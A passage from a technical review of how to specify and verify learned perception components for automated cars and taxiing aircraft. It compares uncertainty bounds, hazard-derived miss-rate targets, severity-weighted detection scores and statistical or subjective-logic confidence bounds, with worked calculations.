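Here α is apparently the permitted chance of being wrong. The coarser question has the stricter bound because a wrong answer could mean driving into something. If the risk is high enough to require the stricter level, the component may only be able to report "obstruction", and the car must choose an action that is safe for both a static object and a vehicle, such as stopping. If the weaker level is enough, the car can use the finer classification and follow the vehicle.

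Czarnecki does not say whether α applies to an image, an encounter or an hour of driving. At ten images per second, one error in 10⁹ images means an error about every 28,000 hours, which is 36,000 times as often as one in 10⁹ hours. He also concedes that nobody can currently assure a learned component to the level that collision avoidance requires. This matters because the stricter row of the table is about avoiding collisions. He sees learned components as useful for reducing risk in a longer-term, anticipatory way.

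Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) object in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* that Salay and colleagues neither worked out an architecture for PURSS nor examined its effect on performance. Their own simulation indicates what such a scheme could gain. In a convoy of two vehicles, the follower must allow for how hard the leader can brake, which depends on the grip of the road. If the follower always assumes the best possible grip for the leader, it needs a gap of 14.7 metres on average with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The average falls to 12.6 metres if a component estimates the grip with a single uncertainty figure and the follower returns to that assumption whenever the figure is too high. It is 10.6 metres if the component supplies a whole distribution, from which the follower takes the smallest value that is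 safe enough. The simulation contained no trained model, so these gains depend on assumed error distributions.

Later papers change how the rules use uncertainty. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) limits the probability that the car needs a larger safety zone than the one it keeps. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses a finite set of labelled data, rather than the model's own confidence, to calculate confidence intervals for how often perception gives each output. A "shield" then blocks any proposed action that could be unsafe. This method also accounts for estimation uncertainty, but the intervals describe only conditions like those in the labelled data.

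### Uncertainty wrappers

PURSS needs a trustworthy uncertainty estimate for each output, and researchers at Fraunhofer IESE have worked on providing it. In 2019, Kläs and Sembach introduced the uncertainty wrapper, software that surrounds a finished model and treats it as a black box. Uncertainty here means the probability that the model's output is wrong in a specified way, such as naming the wrong traffic sign. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains that the wrapper gives an upper bound on this probability at a chosen confidence level.

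The bound comes from a decision tree, which sorts inputs by conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. Each branch ends in a group of inputs with similar error rates. The developers run the model on labelled calibration images not used in training, count the errors in each group and calculate the highest error rate compatible with that count. In operation, the wrapper finds the current image's group and returns that group's bound. A separate part estimates the probability that the car has left the model's intended scope, for example by checking by GPS whether the car is still in Germany.

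The calculation shows how much data a low bound needs. For a group of n independent images without a single error, the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is

u = 1 − 0.001^(1/n)

With 200 images, this is 3.4%. A bound of 0.72% takes at least 956 images without an error.

The figure of 0.72% comes from *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023). The experiment used 1,307 series of photographs taken on the approach to German traffic signs, with artificial rain, haze, dirt and other defects added. The model misclassified 7.89% of the images. A majority vote over all the images of a sign so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. The researchers then gave the uncertainty wrapper information about the whole series, such as how many earlier outputs agreed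 with the vote. In 65.9% of cases, it could guarantee an uncertainty of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. The ordinary wrapper's lowest uncertainty was more than twice as high, and it reached that value in only about half as many cases.

They also tested a simpler way to combine the images, by multiplying their uncertainties. Three images with an uncertainty of 10% each would then have a joint uncertainty of 0.1%. This would be right if the errors were independent, but dirt on a lens affects every image in the series, and the method was strongly overconfident.

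The same dependence casts some doubt on the 99.9% confidence. All the calibration images came from 392 series, each of which the researchers altered in 28 ways. If they calculated the bounds as though the images were independent, the true confidence is lower. They also left out the check on scope, so the experiment provides no evidence about unfamiliar conditions. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) raises the practical problem that the uncertainty is often high enough to trigger countermeasures too frequently.

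### The missing unit and formula

An engineer could not write a requirement from the 2018 position paper alone, because Czarnecki and Salay give no unit for perceptual uncertainty, no formula for combining the seven factors and no numerical bound. They call the paper a first step and leave measuring the factors' effects to later work.

The later work measures uncertainty as the probability of being wrong about a stated fact by more than a stated tolerance. Czarnecki's table gives bounds but does not specify their denominator. Standards may settle such details. Fraunhofer IESE's 30-month project *UncertAInty* aims to describe and measure uncertainty in AI systems as part of developing the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 25223.

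There is still no formula for combining the factors, and the GUM's cannot simply be reused. Adding squared uncertainties requires a function that links each input to the result. Czarnecki and Salay give no function that converts disagreement between labellers, or the share of hidden pedestrians in a dataset, into a probability of missing someone. The factors also overlap. Czarnecki and Salay say that a vague concept increases labelling uncertainty and that poor coverage increases model uncertainty, so a simple sum would count the same cause twice.

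The wrapper shows that a formula is possible for fewer components. Suppose that the chance of being outside the intended scope is 1% and the bound on the chance of error inside it is 0.72%. If every output outside the scope counts as wrong, the total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9928, or 1.7%. The two numbers combine easily because both are probabilities. But the wrapper counts errors against the labels, so it misses errors in the labels. It also leaves out uncertainty from a vague concept. For now, the seven factors are more useful as a checklist of causes to investigate than as rows in an uncertainty budget.

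Expressing the total as a probability of being wrong also brings the proposal closer to its rivals, because the total is then an error rate for real operation. This rate includes an estimate for conditions that nobody has tested, and the main disagreement is over whether that estimate belongs in the requirement.

### Uncertainty that would not change the decision

Even a well-measured uncertainty may not affect what the car does next. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that high uncertainty about a distant object may leave the planned path unchanged, while a confident error close to the path can be dangerous. They therefore measure uncertainty by its effect on the plan. Their system builds several plausible versions of the scene, with different identities and positions for the doubtful objects, and simulates the planner on each. It then estimates the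 expected planning gain, which is how much the cost of the plan would fall if the true version were known.

The system uses this value to decide when to consult a larger AI model in the cloud. In a driving simulator, it made 50% fewer unnecessary requests than a system that sent them at fixed intervals, and its rate of successful trips was more than 6% higher. This supports the claim that many uncertainties are not worth resolving. It doesn't show that planning gain would make a good safety requirement, because the cost also includes travel time, path length and smoothness, so a large gain could just mean a quicker trip.

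Czarnecki and Salay can reply that their bounds vary with the type of fact and the driving situation, so a distant pedestrian behind a barrier can have a loose bound or none. In PURSS, Czarnecki calls a misperception irrelevant to safety if the same actions are safe in the perceived state and the true one. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that a misperception creates a potential risk if the perceived state permits an action that the true state would rule out. Mistaking a parked van for a parked lorry usually doesn't change which actions are safe, but mistaking a pedestrian for a lamp post may let the car pass too close. According to the same review, Salay and others later graded such errors by how much worse they make the worst possible harm.

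The reply also covers confident errors, provided that the bound applies to perceptual uncertainty, meaning the probability of being wrong. Confident errors add to that probability, but they would pass a threshold on output uncertainty.

Setting a separate bound for each situation works less well for differences within a situation. Finer divisions make each bound fit better, but ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, forbids dividing situations so finely that it inappropriately lowers the required safety level. The benefit may also be modest. When Groß, Adler and colleagues let the acceptable uncertainty depend on whether a driver was supervising, the average distance in their convoy fell only from 12.6 to 12.3 metres with a single uncertainty figure, and from 10.6 to 10.4 metres with a full distribution.

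Whether a misperception is relevant also depends on the planner, because the same error can be harmless in a car that keeps a long distance and dangerous in one that follows closely. A supplier who sells one detector to two carmakers may therefore have to meet two sets of bounds, and an update to either carmaker's planner could change the bounds for that carmaker.

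## The case for specifying perception by error rates derived from hazards

A car can hit a pedestrian when its perception component gives the planner a particular wrong output at a critical moment. Some researchers therefore start from the crash and ask how often the wrong outputs that lead to it may occur. This gives them a performance target, a numerical limit that one element must meet for the whole system to meet its risk criterion. A performance target has a defined unit, as in "at most one missed sign in 5,000", whereas Czarnecki and Salay's position paper left open the unit of its bound on uncertainty.

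Test accuracy and the plain miss rate are unsuitable for this purpose because they give a harmless miss in the distance the same weight as a dangerous one nearby. They also ignore timing, because they score each image separately and so count twenty scattered misses the same as twenty in a row. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian for a tenth of a second usually still has a record of where the pedestrian was, but a gap of two seconds can be fatal.

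### From the crash rate to the miss rate

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap between crash targets and test results with two claims from Bloomfield and colleagues' template for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. One claim is that there are at most 89 crashes per million miles. The other is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not connect the two, so nobody can tell whether 87% is enough to meet the crash limit.

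Salay and Czarnecki, who had earlier proposed specifying perception by its uncertainty, offer a template to fill this gap. The template is built from hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving scenario in which a wrong action would cause a crash with the sequences of misperceptions that would lead to that action. In one of their examples, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If the perception component misses an approaching car for long enough, or misjudges its speed, the waiting car turns into the other car's path. The same errors would not belong to any pattern if the waiting car were parked instead.

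For each pattern, the probability of a crash is a product of three factors:

P(crash) = P(crash | scenario, misperceptions) × P(misperceptions | scenario) × P(scenario)

The first factor, the crash rate, is the probability that the misperceptions really end in a collision. Engineers can estimate it by injecting misperceptions into a simulation, or set it to 1 to be on the safe side. The last factor, the scenario rate, comes from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. The misperception rate in the middle is the one that developers can lower by improving the component. Because it can depend heavily on conditions such as rain, darkness or the colour of an object, the template splits it up:

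P(misperceptions | scenario) = Σ P(misperceptions | scenario, condition) × P(condition | scenario)

The sum runs over all conditions, including an ordinary case in which none of the listed conditions applies. Adding the results for all patterns gives the total risk from misperception, which engineers can treat as a budget and divide among the patterns. They must also add an allowance for crashes that no pattern covers. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6% uncovered. However, the list describes crashes by human drivers, so it may miss crashes that people rarely cause but a faulty detector could, such as those from braking hard for a shadow.

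The split helps with components that developers retrain often. A new version of the model changes the measured misperception rates, but the patterns, scenario rates and test sets can stay the same.

### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues tried the template on one pattern, in which a car approaches a stopped car and has to brake. The approaching car drives at up to 40 km/h and processes ten laser scans per second. Its detector, PointPillars, finds objects in the scans, which came from KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in daylight and clear summer weather.

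They first worked out how many misses it takes to cause a crash. From calculations and simulation, they found that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five scans. The car also has a tracker, software that remembers objects between scans and gives one up only after nine consecutive misses. The detector therefore has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times during the approach, which takes up to 55 scans. If every miss is independent and has probability p, the chance of this is

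P(at least 14 misses) = Σ C(55, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ⁱ for i = 14 to 55

where C(55, i) is the number of ways to choose i scans out of 55. Salay and colleagues expected more misses in crowded scenes, with over ten objects within 40 metres, and tested these separately.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Scans tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate, 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
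| Chance of at least 14 misses at that limit | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The total is 0.0000998, or about one approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues assumed one approach every 500 metres, set the crash rate to 1, and obtained an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per scan. This equals a crash every 125 hours, or every 5,000 kilometres. No regulator would accept such a rate, but it is only an upper bound. It assumes a stopped car at every intersection and counts every approach with 14 misses as a crash, even though two separate runs of nine misses would be harmless.

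Almost nine tenths of the total comes from crowded scenes, even though the measured miss rate was lower there. The detector missed three of the 67 crowded scans, a sample small enough to leave a wide margin. Salay and colleagues' approximation understates this margin, since an exact binomial limit would be about 15% and would raise the total roughly sixteenfold. Developers who wanted to reduce the bound should therefore collect more crowded scenes before changing the detector.

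The calculation also shows how much the target depends on the rest of the car. If the tracker dropped an object after four misses instead of nine, nine misses during the approach could be enough to cause a crash. In ordinary scenes, the chance of that many misses is about 0.01, some 900 times the figure in the table. A requirement for the detector alone, such as "at most 5% missed", would be the same with either tracker.

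The weakest assumption is that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars, but concede that if the detector misses an unusual-looking car once, it will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of this kind, these cars alone would add 0.001 to the misperception rate, ten times the total in the case study.

### Twelve images of a no-entry sign

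Pai works in the opposite direction, starting from an acceptable failure rate and deriving a limit for each image. His component, the sign detector for taxiing aircraft, triggers an alert in the cockpit.

Aviation engineers normally assign failure probabilities to hardware only. Hardware wears out at random, whereas a program with a fault fails every time the same input occurs, so for software they require a more rigorous development process the more severe the consequences of a failure would be. A trained model is also deterministic. Pai argues that it still has a failure probability, because chance determines which images it receives:

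P(failure) = Σ P(x) × e(x), summed over all possible images x

P(x) is the probability that image x occurs, and e(x) is 1 if the model's output for that image is wrong and 0 otherwise. The average of e(x), weighted by P(x), is the error rate to expect on new images from the same environment, so Pai can treat it like the failure rate of a hardware part.

The derivation starts with a malfunctioning alert. The safety assessment rates the malfunction as minor because pilots look for the signs themselves and the alert is only a backup. The acceptable limit for minor failures is 0.001 per flight hour. A 2024 assessment of the same system by Dmitriev and colleagues assumed four-hour flights and allocated a tenth of this limit, or 0.0004 per flight, to missed signs. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves the figure to 0.0002 per sign.

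The next step is to work out how many images the component can use for its decision. It must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². This leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 images at ten per second. Pai adopts a window of 12 images from the earlier assessment.

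The component confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i = 7 to 12

where p is the probability of a miss in one image. The result is 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives 0.00005, a quarter of what the safety assessment allows. A component that may miss only one sign in 5,000 can therefore use a model that misses the sign in every tenth image, because the component decides on 12 images together.

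The tolerable miss rate depends on the confirmation threshold. By the same calculation, the model can miss the sign in about 17% of images if the threshold is five detections, but in only about 8% if it is seven. A lower threshold tolerates more misses, but fewer false detections are then enough to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai leaves false alarms to later work and admits that this makes his requirements too optimistic. Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of five and used a Poisson distribution, a cruder approximation, to arrive at an allowed miss rate of 19%. The formula above gives 0.0004 for their values, twice the target.

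### When misses come together

Pai's formula assumes that errors in the 12 images are independent, but the images show the same sign in the same light within about a second. Salay and colleagues explain that independence depends on the cause of the error. Raindrops disturb every scan differently, so errors from rain may be independent, but a surface that reflects laser light poorly can cause the same error in every scan.

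The effect on the result can be very large. In each row of the invented comparison below, the model misses the sign in 10% of images on average and so meets Pai's limit for single images.

| How the misses occur | Chance of missing the sign | Compared with the target of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| In blocks of three successive images | 0.0037 | About 18 times |
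| In 90% of images for 2% of signs, and in 8.4% for all others | 0.020 | 100 times |
| In all 12 images or in none | 0.1 | 500 times |

The third row is probably the most realistic, because a few signs may be faded, dirty or partly hidden. The target can be met only if fewer than one sign in 5,000 is that hard to detect.

Pai admits that successive images are not independent, but says that this does not invalidate the requirements. He assumes independence only to set them, and engineers must later verify the finished component on realistic sequences, in which misses are as closely linked as in operation. The requirements they must verify include the limit of 0.0002, and any detector from the last three rows would fail that test.

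This is a sound defence of the whole set of requirements. It does not support Pai's further claim that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction", if that claim covers the limit for single images. All four detectors in the table meet this limit, but three of them violate the target. His limit of 0.187 on the share of misses within one window comes from the same binomial model and does not solve the problem. Even a detector with independent misses would exceed it in 11% of windows.

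The defence also makes verification harder. The limit for single images was attractive because 26,393 suitable images would be enough to check it. Directly verifying the limit for signs with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. Engineers could still use the limit for single images as an early check during development, as long as nobody treats passing it as evidence that the alert is safe.

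### Weighting misses by their severity

Other researchers avoid the derivation and build the severity of errors into the score. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe such a score. The work is older than the date suggests, since the text cites web pages accessed in June 2020 and compares detectors from that period. The score lies between 0 and 1 and combines a part for detection with a part for tracking:

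S = w_D S_D + w_T S_T

The weights w_D and w_T add up to 1. S_D is the average of two standard measures. One falls with every miss and false alarm, and the other is the mean overlap between detected and labelled boxes. S_T is the equivalent average for tracking, with distance in place of overlap. Volk and colleagues then lower these values if the boxes of nearby objects are imprecise, or if the component detects objects late or misses one that the car might hit.

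To find such objects, they predict the movements of all road users over slightly more than the car's braking time. An undetected object is safety-critical if it would come closer than the safety distance in the RSS driving rules. From the type of object and the speed of impact, they estimate how bad the collision would be and multiply the score by a factor for the worst case:

| Expected result of the collision | Factor |
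|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| Probably a death | 0 |

In one street scene, a detector finds five of nine objects and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall 56%. Its safety score is 0 because one of the missed objects is a cyclist in the car's path, and Volk and colleagues had increased the speeds in the recording so that a collision would follow.

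The safety score can also change which detector looks better. On KITTI recordings, Faster-RCNN had a higher mean average precision than YOLOv3, 0.64 against 0.51, but a slightly lower safety score, 0.46 against 0.48. On a simulated country road, a third detector, RRC, had a mean average precision of only 0.14 but a safety score of 0.79. The road had only two objects, and the one that all three detectors rarely found was too far away to matter.

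Volk and colleagues' score is thus more informative than mean average precision for comparing detectors, but a comparison is not enough for a safety requirement. They chose the factors 0.75 and 0.5 by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into levels, not from the frequency or cost of injuries. On their scale, YOLOv3's score of 0.48 is "good" and means a low probability of minor injuries, although the detector found only 60% of the objects. Their calculation gives no way to convert 0.48 into injuries per hour. The score can also be too strict. In the scene with the cyclist, a single image was enough for a score of 0, while in Salay and colleagues' case study even 13 missed scans would not cause a crash.

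Salay and colleagues deal with severity by repeating the whole argument for each severity level. Fatal crashes then have their own, lower permitted rate, and good detection of parked vans cannot make up for missed cyclists.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Pai's alert would come under aviation rules, which are changing. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took public comments until March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

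*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists four building blocks in EASA's framework: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. Model performance comes under AI assurance, which EASA describes in a 2026 summary as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. The evidence includes robustness tests, performance monitoring, representative data and "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment".

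A high test score alone would not satisfy this description, because it is not linked to the safety assessment. EASA is therefore closer to Pai's approach than to a general demand for accuracy. EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning proposed relating quantitative safety objectives to a model's performance metrics, but Pai found that it did not clarify how to derive a requirement from an objective, which metrics engineers should select or what values would be acceptable. EASA released a new version in June 2026, which AVweb reports also covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

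Pai's method is one candidate for the missing step. Parts of it have informed the work of EUROCAE WG-114 and SAE G-34, two committees writing industry standards for machine learning in aviation. The committees had not published their results when Pai's paper appeared in 2025.

### Rates for conditions that nobody tested

Czarnecki and Salay object that a test result covers only the tested conditions, and their objection also applies to these rates. Pai's formula for the failure rate includes the probability P(x) of each image, so the rate changes with the mix of images even if the model stays the same.

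Defenders of error rates can reply that the objection confuses the requirement with the evidence that a system meets it. Pai limits the probability of a miss in use and, in a separate requirement, the miss rate in the test. If the driverless shuttle tested only on summer images misses too many people in winter, it violates the requirement for use, whatever its test result. The summer images are then poor evidence that the shuttle meets a sensible requirement, and Czarnecki and Salay's bound would need evidence about winter too.

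The template can also adapt measured rates to a new place, because it keeps the misperception rate in each condition separate from how often that condition occurs. Salay and colleagues suggest taking those frequencies from sources such as weather bureaus and vehicle sales statistics. In the case study, at most 4.3% of scenes were crowded. If the car moved to a city where 20% are crowded, the same test results would give a total of 0.00042 instead of 0.0001. The engineers would know before the car drove there that the risk may be four times as high, provided that the detector performs as well in the new city's crowds as in the old one's.

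This works only for conditions on the list. All others are treated as the ordinary case, where performance is usually best. A snowy street with few objects, for example, counts as an ordinary summer scene. Salay and colleagues recognise the problem and want to separate truly ordinary scenes from unlisted unusual ones.

If the list includes snow but the engineers have no tests in it, the only safe assumption is a misperception rate of 1. If 1% of approaches took place in snow, they would add 0.01 to the total, a hundred times the case study's whole result. On that assumption, the engineers would have to test in snow or exclude it from the operational design domain. Czarnecki and Salay would also allow an estimate from other evidence, which could keep the shuttle in service, but no one could check the estimate without collecting and labelling winter images. In safety-critical use, testing or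 excluding the condition is therefore more defensible wherever practicable.

However, a condition can be excluded only if something recognises it. Pai gives this task to the system around the model, which must ensure that the model receives only the kinds of input its developers considered. He also wants developers to include abnormal and extreme inputs when they define the domain, and sees a model's failure on such inputs as a sign that the definition was inadequate. Because the environment may change gradually, he treats a failure rate as valid only while the mix of inputs stays stable.

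None of these measures helps with an unnoticed change. If a delivery company covers its vans in a film that reflects laser light poorly, the calculation still uses an ordinary car's miss rate for a stopped van until a car fails to brake for one.

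## The case for error rates with a stated uncertainty

In their case study of the stopped car, Salay and colleagues replaced each measured miss rate with an upper limit to allow for the limited number of scans. Other researchers make this a general rule. The requirement still limits an error rate, but a single measured rate is never enough to show that a component meets it. Engineers must also state how far the true rate could be from the measured one, given the size of the test, the quality of the data and the differences between the test and the road. The basic reason, given by Lee (2015) in *Uncertainty in Demonstrating Requirements*, is that safety requirements are often fixed limits while the evidence for meeting them is uncertain.

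### Two misses among 1,000 pedestrians

Suppose a detector is allowed to miss at most 0.5% of pedestrians, and it misses two out of 1,000 in a test. The measured miss rate is 0.2%, well within the limit. But a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% would have a 12% chance of missing two or fewer, so the result could easily be luck.

To allow for luck, engineers can calculate an upper bound. They look for the miss rate p at which a result this good would have only a 5% chance:

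Σ C(1000, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0 to 2

The solution is 0.63%. Bounds calculated this way are too low in at most 5% of tests. Since 0.63% is above 0.5%, the data do not show whether the detector meets the requirement. If the engineers had planned a test with 2,000 pedestrians and the detector had missed four, the measured rate would be the same but the bound would be 0.46%, and the detector would pass. They have to fix the number of pedestrians in advance, because if they keep testing until the bound is low enough, they have more than a 5% chance of passing a detector that does not meet the requirement.

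The Bayesian version describes what the engineers know about the miss rate by a probability distribution. Before the test, they might consider every rate between 0 and 1 equally probable. This is their prior. After s misses and r detections, Bayes' rule gives a new distribution, the posterior, whose density is proportional to

pˢ (1 − p)ʳ

This is a beta distribution with the parameters s + 1 and r + 1, here 3 and 999. Its 95% upper bound is again 0.63%. Unlike the other calculation, it also gives the probability that the detector violates the requirement. Given the prior, this probability is 12%, the share of the distribution above 0.5%. The average of the distribution is 3/1,002, or 0.3%, because the prior has the same effect as one additional miss and one additional detection.

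A different prior can change whether the detector passes the same test. If an earlier version missed one pedestrian in 2,000, the engineers could use that result as the prior. The upper bound would then be 0.26%, and the detector would pass. This is legitimate only if the new version behaves like the old one.

### What the interval leaves out

Both calculations account for the size of the test and assume that it is otherwise sound. Burton and Herd (2023) examine this assumption in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. They compare the failure rate in operation with the rate engineers can measure, which comes from a limited set of examples and often describes a substitute property such as recall. They use the term "assurance uncertainty" for the lack of knowledge about the gap between these two rates.

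Burton and Herd trace uncertainty to the input space and task, the data, and the model. Together, these sources largely overlap with Czarnecki and Salay's seven factors. Uncertainty about the task includes an incomplete understanding of what a pedestrian is. One remedy they suggest is to require the system to detect all obstacles, human or not. The data may be unrepresentative or mislabeled. The model may react unpredictably to new situations or to slight changes in an image.

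Burton and Herd then use a scale by the economist Sheila Dow to grade how well anyone can quantify these uncertainties. A confidence interval captures chance variation in the test, but it cannot show whether the evidence is complete, for example whether the 1,000 pedestrians resemble those on the car's route. At the top of the scale, where engineers do not know which features of the world affect the result, Burton and Herd expect mainly qualitative judgement.

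They conclude that a convincing safety argument may be possible if the environment is uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or if the system is uncertain but they understand the environment well. If environment, task and system are all highly uncertain, they consider such an argument "not conceivable" with the methods of 2023. A neural network that looks for pedestrians in unrestricted city traffic seems to fall into this last group. They propose restricting where the system operates and relaxing the restrictions as evidence from operation accumulates.

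### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A year later, Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, proposed a way to put some of these other uncertainties into numbers. They use subjective logic, a calculus developed by Audun Jøsang. It describes an opinion about a statement by three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. From r observations for the statement and s against it, they are

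b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

where W is usually 2. With no observations, u is 1, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution. With the usual settings, this is the same posterior as in the pedestrian example, so up to this point subjective logic only provides a different notation.

The new element is trust discounting. Suppose an engineer has a belief t that a test result is trustworthy. The discounted opinion is

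b′ = t b, d′ = t d, u′ = 1 − t + t u

Distrust thus turns part of the belief and disbelief into uncertainty.

Herd and Burton applied this to a network that recognises construction signs on German roads so that an automated car can hand control back to the driver. It recognised 470 of 480 signs, a recall of 98%. They discounted this result for the model's calibration, measured by the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the model's stated probabilities and the outcomes. They then discounted it again for several assumed levels of coverage. Coverage is the share of possible combinations of conditions, such as rain at night on a wet road, that appear in the dataset. The third column gives the number of test images that would produce each uncertainty without any discount.

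| Discounts | Uncertainty | Equivalent number of images | Lower limit for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 480 | 95.6% |
| Calibration | 0.009 | About 220 | 94% |
| Calibration and 99% coverage | 0.019 | About 100 | 91% |
| Calibration and 90% coverage | 0.108 | About 16 | 70% |

Herd and Burton recommend assuming a recall of at most 94%. They say their limits come from 95% intervals, but the values fit 99% intervals. Before the discount for calibration, the 95% interval for recall runs from 96.2% to 98.9%. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a summary by Fraunhofer IKS, where Herd works, gives lower limits of 96% before the discount and about 95% after it, which do fit 95% intervals. A related paper by Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, uses subjective logic to assess how confidently engineers can claim that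 a component meets a numerical requirement.

### A separate rate for each driving situation

A single miss rate for all conditions can be precise without describing any of them well. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) therefore estimates a failure probability for each driving situation. It divides the operational design domain by features such as rain, wind and time of day. Three features with two values each give eight situations, each with its own opinion about the failure probability. The evidence can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which the component runs in a car without influencing how the car drives.

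It is often uncertain which condition the car is in, so the update splits the evidence between the possible conditions. If the probability of rain is 0.8 and the detector misses a person, the update adds 0.8 of a miss to the opinion for rain and 0.2 to the opinion for dry weather. CUBICS calculates an overall figure with the same weighted sum over conditions as Salay and colleagues' template, but uses a distribution in place of each rate.

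Herd and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data from eight situations whose failure rates they had set. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had converged on these rates, with wider distributions for the rarer situations. This mainly confirms that the calculation works, because the simulated failures followed the method's assumptions exactly. The program also had access to the true situation in every cycle, so the study did not test how well the method splits evidence.

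The other study used YOLOv12, an object detector, and BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images labelled with the weather and time of day. Herd and colleagues trained the detector and counted how many people it found in the 10,000 validation images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
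| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure is close to the one for clear days and hides the poor performance in fog. The 95% interval for recall in fog runs from about 10% to 44%, so even its upper end is far below 65%. The true interval may be somewhat wider, since several of the 22 people could have been in the same image. Herd and colleagues treat the foggy case mainly as a lack of data that calls for more tests or a restriction on driving, but these results already indicate poor recall.

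When Herd and colleagues combined all situations, recall was again 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the simple pooled estimate. This widens the 95% interval from about 0.6 to almost 3 percentage points on either side. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty was 15 to 25 times as high. The recall estimate did not change because the situations had the same weights as in the test images. Unlike a single pooled rate, the results for each situation can be reweighted for other places. Where a tenth of all pedestrians appear in fog at dawn or dusk, they would give a recall of about 61%.

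### How much rests on judgement

The uncertainty in these methods depends partly on numbers that somebody chose. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Herd, Heinemann and colleagues describe a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106. The formula gave an uncertainty of 0.0008. They considered this too low because they knew little about the dataset's quality, so they added more uncertainty without deriving the amount from a measurement.

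Priors have the greatest influence where data are scarce. The BDD100K test set had only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives a recall of 33% for this situation, which comes entirely from the prior assumption that success and failure are equally likely. Changing the prior success rate from 10% to 90% would raise the estimate from 7% to 60%. For people in fog, the same change raises the estimate only from 21.7% to 28.3%, and on clear days it makes almost no difference.

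A more basic problem with the discount for calibration is that a model's stated confidence does not change its recall as long as the returned class stays the same. Herd and Burton argue for the discount on the grounds that poor calibration may lead to misclassifications and so bias the recall. The Brier score also measures more than calibration. Classifier A from the earlier example, which gives every image the same confidence, is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.0475. Herd and Burton's discount would make 1,000 test images count as about 37 for this classifier.

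Herd and Burton accept part of this criticism. They say that their distributions express "subjective trust" and that further studies must assess how well these capture the actual statistical uncertainty. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reply more fully in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, which extends subjective logic to whole safety arguments. They want engineers to count cases where data exist, and otherwise to consult experts systematically, in a way others can review. They recommend a cautious prior with high disbelief when there is little data on whether a claim holds if its support fails. In their example, complete belief in all the evidence leads to a belief of only 0.86 in the main claim, because they assigned 0.95 to each step of the reasoning.

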